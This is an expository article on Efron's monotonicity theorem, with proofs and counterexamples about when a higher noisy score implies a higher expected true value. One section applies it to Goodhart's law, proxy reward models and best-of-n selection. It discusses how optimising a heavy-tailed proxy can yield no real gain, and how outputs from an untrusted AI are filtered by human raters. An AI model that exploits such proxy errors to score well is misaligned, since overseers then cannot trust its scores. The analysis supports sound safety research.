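# Efron's monotonicity theorem: when a higher noisy score means a higher expected true value

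## What the theorem says and the question it answers

Efron's monotonicity theorem is a result in probability theory about noisy measurements. The statistician Bradley Efron published it in 1965. It bears on whether one should always expect the item with the higher score to be better when scores depend partly on luck. For example, an employer may be comparing two applicants' test results, or an engineer may be comparing automatic ratings of two answers from a language model.

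A higher score means a higher expected quality for many kinds of random error, but not for all. When errors are usually small but very occasionally enormous, an outstanding score can be stronger evidence of a huge error than of high quality. An item with an outstanding score can then have a lower expected quality than an item with a good one. Efron's theorem gives a condition under which this cannot happen.

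### The set-up

Write V for the true value of an item, the quantity one wants more of and cannot observe directly. Write X for the error, or noise, and S for the score, the number one does observe:

S = V + X

The equation holds by definition, because the error is the score minus the true value. The substantive claims are the assumptions about V and X. V has probability density f and X has probability density g, where a probability density is a curve whose area over any interval is the probability of landing in that interval. Unless stated otherwise, we assume that X is independent of V, which means that knowing one gives no information about the other and that the density of the pair (v, x) is the product f(v)g(x).

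Now gather, from a very large population, all the items whose score is exactly s, and average their true values. That average is the conditional expectation of V given S = s. As a function of s it is the value curve:

m(s) = E[V | S = s] = ∫ v f(v) g(s − v) dv ÷ ∫ f(v) g(s − v) dv

The formula is a weighted average of the true values. An item with true value v gets the score s only if its error is s − v, so the weight on v is f(v), how common such items are, times g(s − v), how common that error is. The opening question is then whether m ever decreases as s increases.

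Efron's condition concerns the shape of the two densities. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, which means that the logarithm bends downward everywhere on the density's support, the range where the density is positive. (Straight stretches count too.) Oudghiri (2020), in *Generalizations of Efron's theorem*, writes the condition without logarithms:

f(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≥ f(a)^θ · f(b)^(1 − θ), for all a and b and every θ between 0 and 1

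The normal density, or bell curve, is a useful example. The logarithm of the standard normal density, with mean 0 and variance 1, is −x²/2 plus a constant, which is a downward-opening parabola with second derivative −1 everywhere. For a normal density with variance σ², the second derivative is −1/σ² everywhere, as Saumard and Wellner (2014) point out in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, a review of the subject.

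In the tail of a log-concave density, each further unit outward cuts the density by at least as large a proportion as the unit before it, so the tail falls at least exponentially fast. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function, the probability that a random quantity exceeds a given level, falls more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. No heavy-tailed distribution can therefore satisfy Efron's condition. Some light-tailed distributions also fail it, such as one whose density has two separate humps, because the logarithm of the density must bend upward in the valley between them.

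### The theorem in its simple form

If V and X are independent and both have log-concave densities, then m(s) never decreases as s increases.

This is the case of two terms and one quantity of interest. *Stochastic monotonicity of dependent variables given their sum* (Pellerey and Navarro, 2021) states the general result, which covers any number of independent log-concave terms and any function that is non-decreasing in each of them. Although m never decreases, it can flatten out.

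Suppose V and X are both standard normal. Since they have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, E[V | S = s] and E[X | S = s] are equal. The two expectations add up to s, so m(s) = s/2. For example, the expected true value at a score of 4 is 2.

A rising value curve guarantees only that a higher-scoring item has a higher expected true value, because individual items scatter around the predicted average. Among items with score s in this example, the true value is normal with mean s/2 and variance 1/2. If one item scores 4 and another, drawn separately, scores 3, their true values differ by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring item is therefore better about 69% of the time and worse the other 31%.

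The derivation of s/2 used only the fact that V and X have the same distribution, so it also works for many densities that are not log-concave. Log-concavity is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a value curve that never falls. If a density is not log-concave, we know only that the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Shrinkage and decline

A score of 4 that predicts a value of 2 is an example of regression to the mean, or shrinkage, in which m rises more slowly than s. High scores therefore overestimate the true values on average. In the normal example the expected error s − m(s) is s/2, so it grows with the score. The ranking is still sound, because halving every score corrects the predictions without changing the order of the items.

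Decline differs in that m itself falls as the score rises. For some scores s₁ < s₂, m(s₂) < m(s₁), so a person who picks the item scoring s₂ should expect to end up with less than if they had picked the one scoring s₁. For example, an examiner might occasionally add ten points to a paper by mistake. If scores above nine are very rare without this mistake, a score of ten probably belongs to an average candidate who received the extra points, and a candidate who scored four is the better choice. Rescaling the scores while keeping their order can't fix this, because the higher score would still go with the lower expected value.

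Discussions of noisy scores often confuse these two effects, but under Efron's conditions we can separate them exactly. The theorem is symmetric in V and X, so the expected error given the score, E[X | S = s] = s − m(s), never decreases either. Since neither m(s) nor s − m(s) can fall, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by between zero and one point. Under these conditions, shrinkage is therefore normal and can be severe, but decline is impossible.

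### From Pólya frequency functions to Efron

The mathematics is older than Efron's paper and did not originally concern selection. In 1951 I. J. Schoenberg published "On Pólya frequency functions", about a family of functions he named after George Pólya. Karlin, Proschan and Barlow (1961) gave the definition in the form that statisticians were using shortly before Efron wrote. For a density p, two increasing lists of numbers, x₁ < … < xₘ and y₁ < … < yₘ, define an m × m matrix with entries p(xᵢ − yⱼ). The density is a Pólya frequency density of order k if the determinant of this matrix is never negative, for any such lists and every m up to k.

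Order one requires only that p is never negative. Order two adds one inequality:

p(x₁ − y₁) p(x₂ − y₂) ≥ p(x₁ − y₂) p(x₂ − y₁)

The densities that satisfy it are exactly the log-concave ones. Higher orders are more demanding, and the normal density meets all of them.

The inequality has a direct reading for noisy scores. Let p be the density g of the error, let the x's be two scores and let the y's be two true values. Items of true value y produce scores with density g(x − y), a copy of the error density moved along by y. Where the densities are positive, dividing through gives

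g(x₂ − y₂) / g(x₂ − y₁) ≥ g(x₁ − y₂) / g(x₁ − y₁)

The left side is the likelihood of the higher true value relative to the lower one at the higher score, and the right side is the same ratio at the lower score. So for every pair of true values, a higher score shifts relative likelihood towards the higher one. Statisticians call this property a monotone likelihood ratio. According to Saumard and Wellner's review, shifted copies of a density have this property if and only if the density is log-concave. The terms log-concave, PF₂ and increasing likelihood ratio all refer to the same class of densities.

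Efron came to the subject through Samuel Karlin, the first author of the 1961 paper. He finished at Caltech in 1960 and went to Stanford as a graduate student, where he started out working for Karlin, as he told Narasimhan (2020) in *An Interview with Bradley Efron*. Efron's paper, "Increasing properties of Pólya frequency functions", appeared in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* in 1965. Oudghiri finds the title a little misleading because the paper deals only with log-concave densities, the second-order case.

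*Efron's monotonicity property for measures on R^2* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) lists later uses of the theorem in queueing theory, economics, combinatorics and statistical testing. One of them is very close to the question about scores. Hwang and Stefanski (1994) considered an outcome that rises on average with some quantity U, which the researcher can measure only with an added error. They used Efron's result to show that the outcome also rises on average with the measurement if U and the error are independent and log-concave. When the outcome is U itself, this means that m never falls.

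### Goodhart's law and the worry about extreme selection

In AI, the question also arose from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone tries to use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four groups. The group it calls regressional is the set-up above, with a metric equal to the goal plus normal noise. Selecting for a high metric selects for both the goal and the noise, so when the metric is large, the goal will be predictably smaller than the metric.

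Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect the most fundamental of the four and say that no choice of metric avoids it. In their model, the effect is only shrinkage. They note that items above a cut-off still have a higher expected goal than items in general. If the goal is normally distributed, as the noise is, both are log-concave, so the expected goal cannot fall as the metric rises. The other three forms involve something beyond noise. In the extremal form, the relation between metric and goal changes at high values, as with a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. In the causal form, someone's intervention breaks the relation, and in the adversarial form, other people with their own aims break it. Efron's theorem does not apply when any of these makes the error depend on the true value.

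In AI work, the score is often a proxy reward. It comes from a reward model, a learned function that scores AI outputs in place of human judgement. True value is hard to observe, so experimenters use a more trusted score, called a gold reward, to represent it. Developers then apply a selection rule, a way of choosing items by score. One such rule keeps every output above a threshold. Another, best-of-n, draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Computers make it easy to raise n, so selection can become far more extreme than an employer could manage with a pile of test results.

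*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what happens then. It starts from the common intuition that optimising an imperfect proxy hard enough will eventually stop delivering the goal. The mathematical objection is that m is a straight line in the normal model, so each additional unit of score adds the same amount of expected true value, however high the score. The essay replies that the normal model is too favourable, because extreme values become rare so quickly in it. Fewer than 1% of normal draws that lie more than four standard deviations above the mean also exceed five. When large values of both parts of the score become rare that quickly, a very high total most likely comes from a moderate amount of each.

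Heavy tails reverse this. Far out in a heavy tail, a value one unit larger is almost as probable, and a very high total most likely comes from one huge component and one ordinary one. If V and X have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the huge component is the true value half the time. The average true value is still s/2, although hardly any item has a true value near that. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the huge component is nearly always the error, and the expected true value rises under mild selection but falls again as selection becomes severe.

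The end point of that process is collapse, or in the essay's phrase "catastrophic Goodhart": the expected true value of selected items falls back to the average of unselected items as selection grows extreme. For a threshold t,

E[V | S ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

Selection has then increased only the error. (Manheim and Garrabrant also write of a collapse, but they mean the breakdown of the statistical relation between goal and proxy.) The essay applies this to a plan for getting alignment research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend, from an untrusted AI by generating many documents and keeping those that human raters score highest. If the quality of the documents is light-tailed and the raters' errors are heavy-tailed, the top-rated proposal may be no better in expectation than a random one. The essay acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption here, since ambitious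 proposals probably vary more in quality and are also harder to rate.

Collapse cannot occur where Efron's conditions hold. The average of m over all scores is E[V], so if m never falls and is not constant, it must eventually rise above E[V] and stay there. Efron's theorem also applies to every pair of scores, including the moderate ones among which most actual choices are made. The essay's results describe only the limit of ever harder selection. They would not reveal the problem with the examiner who sometimes adds ten points, because his scores become informative again far above ten.

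## Proving that the expected true value cannot fall

The simple form of the theorem assumes that the true value V and the error X both have log-concave densities. A short proof requires only the error's density to be log-concave. If X is independent of V and has a log-concave density g, then m(s₁) ≤ m(s₂) for any two scores s₁ < s₂, where m(s) is the expected true value given a score of s.

High true values are more likely relative to low ones at the higher score than at the lower score. Going from the lower score to the higher one therefore shifts the distribution of true values towards high values, which cannot lower the expected true value.

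### Four errors on a line

Take two true values v₁ < v₂ and two scores s₁ < s₂. An item of true value v gets the score s exactly when its error is s − v, so there are four errors to compare. The smallest is s₁ − v₂, when the better item gets the lower score. The largest is s₂ − v₁, when the worse item gets the higher score. The remaining two, s₁ − v₁ and s₂ − v₂, lie in between. With true values 0 and 1 and scores 2 and 4, they fall like this:

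```
 ----•-----------•-----------•-----------•----
     1           2           3           4
  s₁ − v₂     s₁ − v₁     s₂ − v₂     s₂ − v₁
```

The inner errors sit symmetrically between the outer ones, each at a distance v₂ − v₁ from one end. Let t be the fraction (s₂ − s₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁ + v₂ − v₁), which is 2/3 in the example. Then each inner error is a weighted average of the outer two:

s₁ − v₁ = t(s₁ − v₂) + (1 − t)(s₂ − v₁)

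s₂ − v₂ = (1 − t)(s₁ − v₂) + t(s₂ − v₁)

Because log g is concave, its value at a weighted average of two points is at least the same weighted average of its values at those points. Apply this to both lines and add the results. Each outer error then appears with total weight t + (1 − t) = 1, so

log g(s₁ − v₁) + log g(s₂ − v₂) ≥ log g(s₁ − v₂) + log g(s₂ − v₁)

Taking exponentials gives the four-point inequality:

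g(s₁ − v₁) g(s₂ − v₂) ≥ g(s₁ − v₂) g(s₂ − v₁)

This is the order-two condition on Pólya frequency densities, and Saumard and Wellner derive it the same way in their review. Rearranging this inequality as a comparison of ratios gives the monotone likelihood ratio property. If the error in the example is standard normal, a true value of 1 is about 4.5 times as likely as a true value of 0 to produce a score of 2, and about 33 times as likely to produce a score of 4.

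### Reweighting the true values

Bayes' rule gives the density of V among the items with score s:

p(v | s) = f(v) g(s − v) ÷ h(s), where h(s) = ∫ f(u) g(s − u) du

The denominator h(s) is the density of the score itself. Now divide the density at s₂ by the density at s₁. The factor f(v) cancels, which leaves

p(v | s₂) = w(v) p(v | s₁), where w(v) = [g(s₂ − v) ÷ g(s₁ − v)] × [h(s₁) ÷ h(s₂)]

The second bracket does not depend on v. The four-point inequality implies that the first bracket never decreases as v increases, so w never decreases either. For example, if the error is normal with variance σ_X², w(v) is a constant times exp((s₂ − s₁)v/σ_X²), which increases with the true value v.

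Both densities have area one, so the average of w among the items with score s₁ is one. Since w never decreases, it is at most one up to some true value and at least one beyond it. Going from s₁ to s₂ therefore moves probability from low true values to high ones.

### Why the average cannot fall

Write E₁ for an average over the items with score s₁. Then E₁[w(V)] = 1 and E₁[V w(V)] = m(s₂), so

m(s₂) − m(s₁) = E₁[V w(V)] − E₁[V] E₁[w(V)]

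The right side is the covariance of V and w(V) among those items. Both are non-decreasing functions of V, and two non-decreasing functions of the same random quantity never have a negative covariance (Chebyshev's association inequality).

To prove the inequality, draw a second item independently from those with score s₁ and call its true value V′. If V is larger than V′, then w(V) is at least as large as w(V′), and if V is smaller, w(V) is at most w(V′). The product (V − V′)(w(V) − w(V′)) is therefore never negative, and neither is its average. Multiplying out, and using the fact that V and V′ are independent with the same distribution, gives

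E₁[(V − V′)(w(V) − w(V′))] = 2E₁[V w(V)] − 2E₁[V] E₁[w(V)]

This is twice the covariance, so m(s₂) ≥ m(s₁), which completes the proof.

The two sides are equal only if w is constant over the true values that occur at score s₁. This can happen if, for example, V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error has the Laplace density ½e^(−|x|), whose logarithm is made of two straight lines. For any score above 1, every possible true value requires a positive error, and the likelihood of v₂ relative to v₁ is e^(v₂ − v₁) regardless of the score. The value curve is therefore flat at 1/(e − 1), or about 0.58, from a score of 1 upward, so a score of 50 gives the same expected true value as a score of 1.

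### Zero densities and infinite means

Two details need care. The definition of w divides by g(s₁ − v), which can be zero, as it is for a uniform error outside its range. One can avoid the division by putting the last two steps into a single formula:

2h(s₁)h(s₂)[m(s₂) − m(s₁)] = ∬ (v′ − v) [g(s₁ − v)g(s₂ − v′) − g(s₁ − v′)g(s₂ − v)] f(v) f(v′) dv dv′

When v′ > v, the four-point inequality makes the square bracket non-negative. When v′ < v, both (v′ − v) and the bracket change sign, so the integrand is still non-negative. The four-point inequality also holds when g can be zero. If g is zero at either outer error, the right side is zero, so the inequality holds. If g is positive at both, it is also positive at every point between them, because a log-concave density is positive on a single interval. The theorem does not cover scores with h(s) = 0, which lie outside the range of the density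 of S.

We must also check that m(s) is finite, which log-concavity helps to show. Saumard and Wellner's review uses the fact that every log-concave density lies below e^(b − a|x|) for some constants a > 0 and b. For a fixed score s, |v| g(s − v) is therefore bounded in v, so the integral in the numerator of m(s) converges for any distribution of V. The value curve exists even when V has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite.

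### Only the error has to be log-concave

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of f, so it still works if V's distribution has several humps, a heavy tail or only two possible values (in which case sums replace the integrals over v). Saumard and Wellner also noted in 2017, while proving Efron's theorem, that log-concavity of one term is enough to make the other term's conditional distribution shift upward as the sum increases.

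This is useful to someone choosing by score. True values are hard to observe, so their distribution is hard to check, but measuring the same item repeatedly often reveals something about the errors. The proof still requires the error to be independent of the true value, because the formula for p(v | s) uses the same error density g for every v. If g changed with v, the cancellation in the second step would no longer leave a ratio that the four-point inequality applies to.

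The third step also works with any non-decreasing function of V in place of V. For a threshold c, one such function is 1 when V exceeds c and 0 otherwise. Its average at score s is the probability that V exceeds c given that score, so this probability never falls as the score rises. This holds for every c, a property that economists call first-order stochastic dominance.

Economists know the result through Paul Milgrom's 1981 work on when an observation counts as good news. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of graduate lecture notes, gives the definition and a proof. One observation is "more favorable" than another if it leads to a higher distribution of the unknown quality, in the sense of first-order dominance, whatever distribution one started from. This holds if and only if the likelihood ratio inequality holds for every pair of qualities. (Milgrom's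 own theorem, as Liang explains, is the version with strict inequalities.) The proof works with odds. Apply the four-point inequality to every pair consisting of one true value at or below c and one above it, weight each pair by how common the two values are, and add up. The result is

P(V > c | s₂) ÷ P(V ≤ c | s₂) ≥ P(V > c | s₁) ÷ P(V ≤ c | s₁)

so the odds of clearing the bar never fall.

Xie (2026), in *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, applies the argument to empirical Bayes statistics, which estimates many similar quantities at once and uses the whole collection to interpret each one. One example is estimating the effect of each of many teachers on test scores, where every estimate is a true effect plus an error. Each interval runs between two quantiles of the true effect given its estimate. Xie proves that if the error is log-concave, these quantiles never decrease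 as the estimate rises, for any distribution of true effects. The proof starts from the same ratio of densities. Since p(v | s₂) and p(v | s₁) have equal total area and their ratio never decreases as v rises, their difference can change sign only once, from negative to positive. The area below any given true value is therefore no larger at s₂.

For selection, this means the median true value cannot fall either, so a few extraordinary items cannot be the only reason the average does not fall. Xie adds that the ordering does not make the quantiles easier to estimate from data. The ordering holds for every distribution of true effects, so it does not rule any of them out.

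### How fast the expected true value can rise

The earlier upper bound, one point of true value per point of score, comes from exchanging V and X in the proof. If V has a log-concave density and is independent of the error, the expected error s − m(s) never decreases, whatever the distribution of the error, so

m(s₂) − m(s₁) ≤ s₂ − s₁

The slope of the value curve m is therefore at least zero when the error has a log-concave density, and at most one when the true value does.

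If the error is log-concave but the true value is not, the expected true value can rise much faster than the score. Let V be −2 or 2 with equal probability and let the error be standard normal. Then m(s) = 2 tanh(2s), which has slope 4 at a score of zero. At a score of 0.5, the expected true value is about 1.5. It is higher than the score, contrary to the usual shrinkage, because V cannot be 0.5 and is far more likely to be 2 than −2. Ranking items by score still puts them in order of expected true value.

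In their 2017 paper, Saumard and Wellner give a finer version of the way the score divides between its two parts. For smooth densities, and for each true value v,

p(v | s) = ∂/∂s P(V > v | S = s) + ∂/∂s P(X > x | S = s), with the last term taken at x = s − v

Summing this over all v shows that the slopes of the two expectations add up to one. When both densities are log-concave, neither term on the right can be negative, so the probability that V exceeds a bar v rises by at most p(v | s) per unit of score. It can therefore rise quickly only if many of the items with that score have true values close to v.

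### The slope as a covariance

If the error density is smooth, one can differentiate m directly instead of comparing two scores. Write g = exp(−φ), so that φ is convex exactly when g is log-concave. Differentiating the numerator and denominator of m(s), and using g′ = −φ′g, gives

m′(s) = Cov(V, −φ′(s − V) | S = s)

Because φ is convex, φ′ never decreases. As v rises, s − v falls, so −φ′(s − v) never decreases. The slope is again the covariance of two non-decreasing functions of V, and the argument with an independent copy shows that it is not negative. Saumard and Wellner use the derivative formula to prove this special case of Efron's theorem in their review. For error densities with kinks or jumps, they first add a small independent normal term to the error, which keeps its density log-concave, and then let that term shrink to zero. The proof that compares two scores does not need this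 smoothing.

For normal error with variance σ_X², φ′(x) = x/σ_X² and the formula becomes

m′(s) = Var(V | S = s) ÷ σ_X²

The slope at a given score is the variance of V among items with that score, divided by the noise variance. The value curve is therefore steeper where items with the same score differ more in true value. In the example with values of −2 and 2, the two values are equally likely at a score of zero, so the remaining variance is 4, which gives the slope of 4 found above. If V is also normal, with variance σ_V², the remaining variance is σ_V²σ_X²/(σ_V² + σ_X²) at every score, so m is a straight line with slope σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²). Unless V is constant, some variance remains at every score, so with normal error the value curve is strictly increasing.

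A second formula gives the upper bound. Write f = exp(−ψ). For independent V and X, the general derivative formula in Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper reduces to

m′(s) = 1 − Cov(V, ψ′(V) | S = s)

If V is log-concave, ψ′ never decreases, the covariance is not negative, and the slope is at most one.

### Errors that are not log-concave

Suppose one wants a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution of V. Then log-concave error is necessary as well as sufficient, and a V with only two values is enough to prove it. If g is not log-concave, there are two errors a < b with midpoint c such that

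g(a) g(b) > g(c)²

Concavity at midpoints implies full concavity for any measurable function, as Saumard and Wellner's review notes in proving the converse of the likelihood ratio property. Let d = c − a be half the distance between a and b, and let V be 0 or d with equal probability. The odds in favour of the higher value are g(a)/g(c) at a score of c, and g(c)/g(b) at the higher score b. By the displayed inequality, the second ratio is smaller than the first, so m(b) < m(c). If g(c) is zero, an item scoring c certainly has the higher value and an item scoring b certainly has the lower one. Liang's proof of the converse half of Milgrom's theorem also uses two qualities with equal prior probability.

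If the noise has a Cauchy density, which is proportional to 1/(1 + x²) and has a very heavy tail, the expected true value can fall as the score rises. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability. At a score of 2, the likelihood ratio is 5 to 2 in favour of V = 1, so m(2) is about 0.71. At a score of 3, the ratio is only 2 to 1, so m(3) is about 0.67. The expected true value peaks at a score of about 1.6 and then falls back towards 0.5, the average for all items.

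The expected true value can fall even when the error has no heavy tail. Liang reports a theorem of Chambers and Healy (2011) that for every bounded, non-constant V, there is an additive error with mean zero, a symmetric single-peaked density and a bounded range for which some higher score leads to a strictly lower distribution of true values. For example, let V be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error density be flat between −1 and 1, then drop to a tenth of that height and stay flat out to −3 and 3. At a score of 1.9, true values above 0.9 correspond to errors in the high part of the density and all others to errors in the low part, so the highest values get ten times the weight of the others and m(1.9) is about 0.71. At a score of 2.5, every true value corresponds to an error in the low part, so the score carries no information and m(2.5) is 0.5. The expected true value falls even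 though V is log-concave and the error is bounded.

These results show that for each error density that is not log-concave there is some V for which m falls, and for each bounded, non-constant V there is some error that makes it fall. With other pairings, the same error density or the same V can give an m that never falls. For example, if V and X are independent and have the same distribution with a finite mean, m(s) is s/2 whatever the shape of that distribution, by the symmetry argument already given for two normal variables. A finite mean is sufficient but not necessary. If V and X are independent and have the same Cauchy distribution, neither has a mean, but the integrals that define m(s) converge, and m(s) is still s/2.

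When V and the noise are identically distributed, the average of V rises with the score, but the rest of its distribution may not. For two Cauchy variables, the expected true value rises from 5 at a score of 10 to 50 at a score of 100, while integrating the conditional density shows that the probability that V exceeds 1 falls from about 67% to about 64%. The item scoring 100 is the better choice for someone who wants the highest average, but the item scoring 10 is slightly more likely to satisfy someone who only needs a true value above 1.

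## The full theorem for several terms and functions of all of them

The results so far each concern one part of a two-part score. Efron proved a broader result, in which the score is a sum of any number of independent terms and the quantity of interest can depend on all of them at once. For example, an exam mark might be the sum of a candidate's ability, their luck with the questions and the examiner's leniency. One could then ask how likely it is that a candidate with a given mark is able and also had a lenient examiner.

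Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent terms with log-concave densities, and let S be their sum. Let Ψ be a function of n numbers that never decreases when one of them increases and the others stay the same. Efron's theorem is that, wherever the expectation exists,

E[Ψ(X₁, …, Xₙ) | S = s] never decreases as s increases.

With two terms V and X and the function Ψ(v, x) = v, this is the statement that the value curve m never falls.

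### Why both terms now need log-concave densities

The proof that m never falls required only the error to be log-concave, because it averaged a function of V alone. Efron's theorem covers every non-decreasing Ψ, including Ψ(v, x) = x, whose conditional expectation is the expected error. By symmetry, the expected error never falls if V is log-concave.

In the earlier example, where V is −2 or 2 and the error is standard normal, a higher score can mean a lower expected error. The expected error at a score of s is s − 2 tanh(2s), which falls from about 1.02 at a score of −0.5 to about −1.02 at a score of 0.5. It falls because the expected true value rises by more than three points over that interval, while the score rises by only one.

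As in the simple form, log-concavity is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose V and X have gamma densities, proportional to x^(a−1)e^(−x) and x^(b−1)e^(−x) on the positive numbers. By a standard property of gamma variables, the share of the score that comes from V is independent of the score. Doubling the score therefore doubles every quantile of V and every quantile of X. The conclusion of Efron's theorem holds for all positive a and b, even though the logarithm of V's density is strictly convex when a is below 1.

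### Two terms: lining up the items

Fix a score s and line up all the items with that score in order of true value. Let q_s(u) be the true value a fraction u of the way up the line, which is the u-quantile of V given S = s. Let r_s(u) be the u-quantile of the error given the same score. Since every item in the line has the same total, an item with a higher true value has a lower error. The item a fraction u of the way up in true value is therefore a fraction 1 − u of the way up in error:

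q_s(u) + r_s(1 − u) = s

(If a quantile function jumps, this can fail at the jump, but there are at most countably many jumps and they do not affect an integral.) Averaging Ψ along the line gives

E[Ψ(V, X) | S = s] = ∫₀¹ Ψ(q_s(u), r_s(1 − u)) du

Because the error is log-concave, the probability that V exceeds any threshold never falls as the score s rises, so for fixed u the quantile q_s(u) never falls either. Because V is log-concave, the same result with V and X exchanged shows that r_s(1 − u) never falls. Since neither argument of Ψ falls, Ψ does not fall at any u, and neither does its average over u, which proves the theorem for two terms.

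The proof comes from Saumard and Wellner (2017), *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²*, but their formula for the average contains a mistake. Inside the integral they write Ψ(q_s(u), r_s(u)), with both quantiles at the same u, so the two arguments do not add up to s. For two standard normal terms and a score of 1, for example, the 90% quantiles of V and X are both about 1.41, which add up to about 2.81. Replacing the second u with 1 − u corrects the formula. Their conclusion still holds, because each quantile is non-decreasing in s at every fixed u.

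The equation q_s(u) + r_s(1 − u) = s also strengthens the earlier bound on the slope of m, extending it from the average true value to every quantile. Neither quantile in the equation falls as s rises, and their sum rises exactly as fast as s, so each extra point of score raises the median, or any other quantile of the true value, by between zero and one point.

The argument used independence only to show that both conditional distributions shift upward as the sum increases. For any pair of random variables, dependent or not, the expectation of every non-decreasing Ψ rises with the sum if and only if both conditional distributions shift upward. Oudghiri calls this property "restricted" monotonicity for functions of one term and "strong" monotonicity for functions of both terms, so the two are equivalent for pairs.

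### An example: both terms positive

Let V and X be standard normal and let Ψ be 1 when both are positive and 0 otherwise. Increasing either term can only change Ψ from 0 to 1, so the theorem applies. The expectation of Ψ given a score of s is the probability that an item with that score is better than average and had a favourable error.

If s is zero or less, this probability is zero. If s is positive, both terms are positive exactly when V lies between 0 and s. Given the score, V is normal with mean s/2 and variance 1/2, so

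P(V > 0 and X > 0 | S = s) = 2Φ(s/√2) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The result is about 0.52 at a score of 1 and 0.84 at a score of 2. Pairing both quantiles at the same u would have given Φ(s/√2), which is about 0.76 at a score of 1.

The theorem gives no guarantee for the probability that an item is better than average and had an unfavourable error, because this event becomes less likely as X increases. The probability is 0.5 at a score of 0, about 0.24 at 1 and about 0.08 at 2. The highest scores are therefore a poor place to look for good items that had bad luck, even though both densities are log-concave.

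### From two terms to many

Two terms with a fixed sum have one degree of freedom, so a single number u could describe both. Three terms with a fixed sum have two degrees of freedom, so the quantile argument no longer works directly. Efron instead used induction on the number of terms, and Saumard and Wellner give his argument in their review.

Suppose the theorem holds for n − 1 terms. Let T = X₁ + … + Xₙ₋₁ be the sum of all the terms except the last, and define

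Λ(t, x) = E[Ψ(X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁, x) | T = t]

This averages Ψ over the first n − 1 terms when their sum is t and the last term is x. Since the last term is independent of the others,

E[Ψ(X₁, …, Xₙ) | S = s] = E[Λ(T, Xₙ) | T + Xₙ = s]

The right side involves only the two terms T and Xₙ. The function Λ never decreases in t, by the theorem for n − 1 terms. It never decreases in x either, because Ψ never decreases in x and Λ averages Ψ over a distribution that does not depend on x. The two-term theorem therefore completes the proof, provided that T has a log-concave density. Each term in T has one, but we still need to show that their sum does.

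The one-variable result supplies the missing fact. Let V and X be independent and log-concave, write the density of V as f = exp(−ψ), and let h be the density of S = V + X. If f is smooth, differentiating the integral for h gives

−h′(s)/h(s) = E[ψ′(V) | S = s]

The left side is minus the slope of log h. On the right, ψ′ is non-decreasing because V is log-concave. Since X is also log-concave, the expectation of ψ′ given the score never falls as the score rises. The slope of log h therefore never rises, so h is log-concave. The argument is not circular, because the one-variable proof did not use the shape of h. Densities with kinks or jumps need the same smoothing step as the earlier derivative formula for m.

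This fact is older than Efron's theorem. According to Saumard and Wellner's review, Ibragimov proved it in 1956 as part of a stronger result. He showed that a variable has a log-concave density exactly when adding it to any independent single-peaked variable gives a single-peaked sum.

For someone choosing by score, errors from several independent sources are no harder to handle than one. If a rating contains a normal error from the rater's mood and an independent uniform error from the choice of question, the total error is log-concave, and m cannot fall as the score rises, provided the total error is independent of the true value. The method also shows that if the second derivative of log f is at most −1/σ² everywhere and that of log g is at most −1/τ², then the second derivative of log h is at most −1/(σ² + τ²). For normal densities all three bounds are equalities, and the last is the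 rule that variances add.

Efron also showed that the theorem still holds if we know that each term lies in some interval, because restricting a log-concave density to an interval leaves it log-concave. He also showed that if we know only that the score lies between two limits, the expected value of Ψ never falls when either limit rises.

### Whole-number scores

Many scores are counts, such as the number of correct answers or of defects found. For a term that takes only whole-number values, with probability p_x of the value x, the condition corresponding to log-concavity is

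p_x² ≥ p_(x−1) p_(x+1), for every whole number x

Efron noted that his theorem still holds for such terms. The proofs carry over with sums in place of integrals. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, satisfies the condition because p_x² is (x + 1)/x times the product on the right. Suppose a detector counts real events with a Poisson mean of 6 and false alarms with a Poisson mean of 2. Each recorded event is real with probability 3/4, so m(s) = 3s/4, and a count of 12 corresponds to 9 real events on average.

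The displayed inequality is sufficient only if the values with positive probability form an unbroken run. For example, an error that is 0 or 3 with equal probability satisfies the inequality at every x, because the product on the right is always zero. Suppose the true value V is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. A score of 2 can arise only from a true value of 2, but a score of 3 arises equally often from true values of 0 and 3, so the expected true value falls from 2 to 1.5 as the score rises from 2 to 3.

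*A queueing theoretical proof of increasing property of Polya frequency functions* (Daduna and Szekli, 1996) gives an elementary proof of Efron's theorem for non-negative terms, using queueing theory. In a standard model of a closed network, a fixed number of customers move between several service points. The long-run queue lengths have the same distribution as independent whole-number terms, given that they sum to the number of customers. If those terms are log-concave, adding a customer cannot reduce the expected value of any non-decreasing function of the queue lengths. For example, it cannot reduce the probability that every service point is busy.

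### Oudghiri's generalisations

Oudghiri proved a version of the theorem for Pólya frequency densities of higher order. It replaces the single non-decreasing function with functions φ₁, …, φₖ for which the k × k determinant with entries φᵢ(vⱼ) is never negative when v₁ ≤ … ≤ vₖ. If V and X are independent and have Pólya frequency densities of order k, then the functions s ↦ E[φᵢ(V) | S = s] have the same property.

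For k = 2 with φ₁ = 1, the determinant is φ₂(v₂) − φ₂(v₁), so the condition is that φ₂ never decreases, and the result is the familiar one about a function of V. The case k = 3 gives a new result. With the functions 1, v and φ(v), the determinant is never negative exactly when φ is convex. If φ is convex and the value curve is strictly increasing, the theorem implies that E[φ(V) | S = s] is a convex function of m(s). For example, with two standard normal terms and φ(v) = v², the expectation is m(s)² + 1/2. So if a reward grows faster and faster with the true value, the expected reward does the same with the expected true value.

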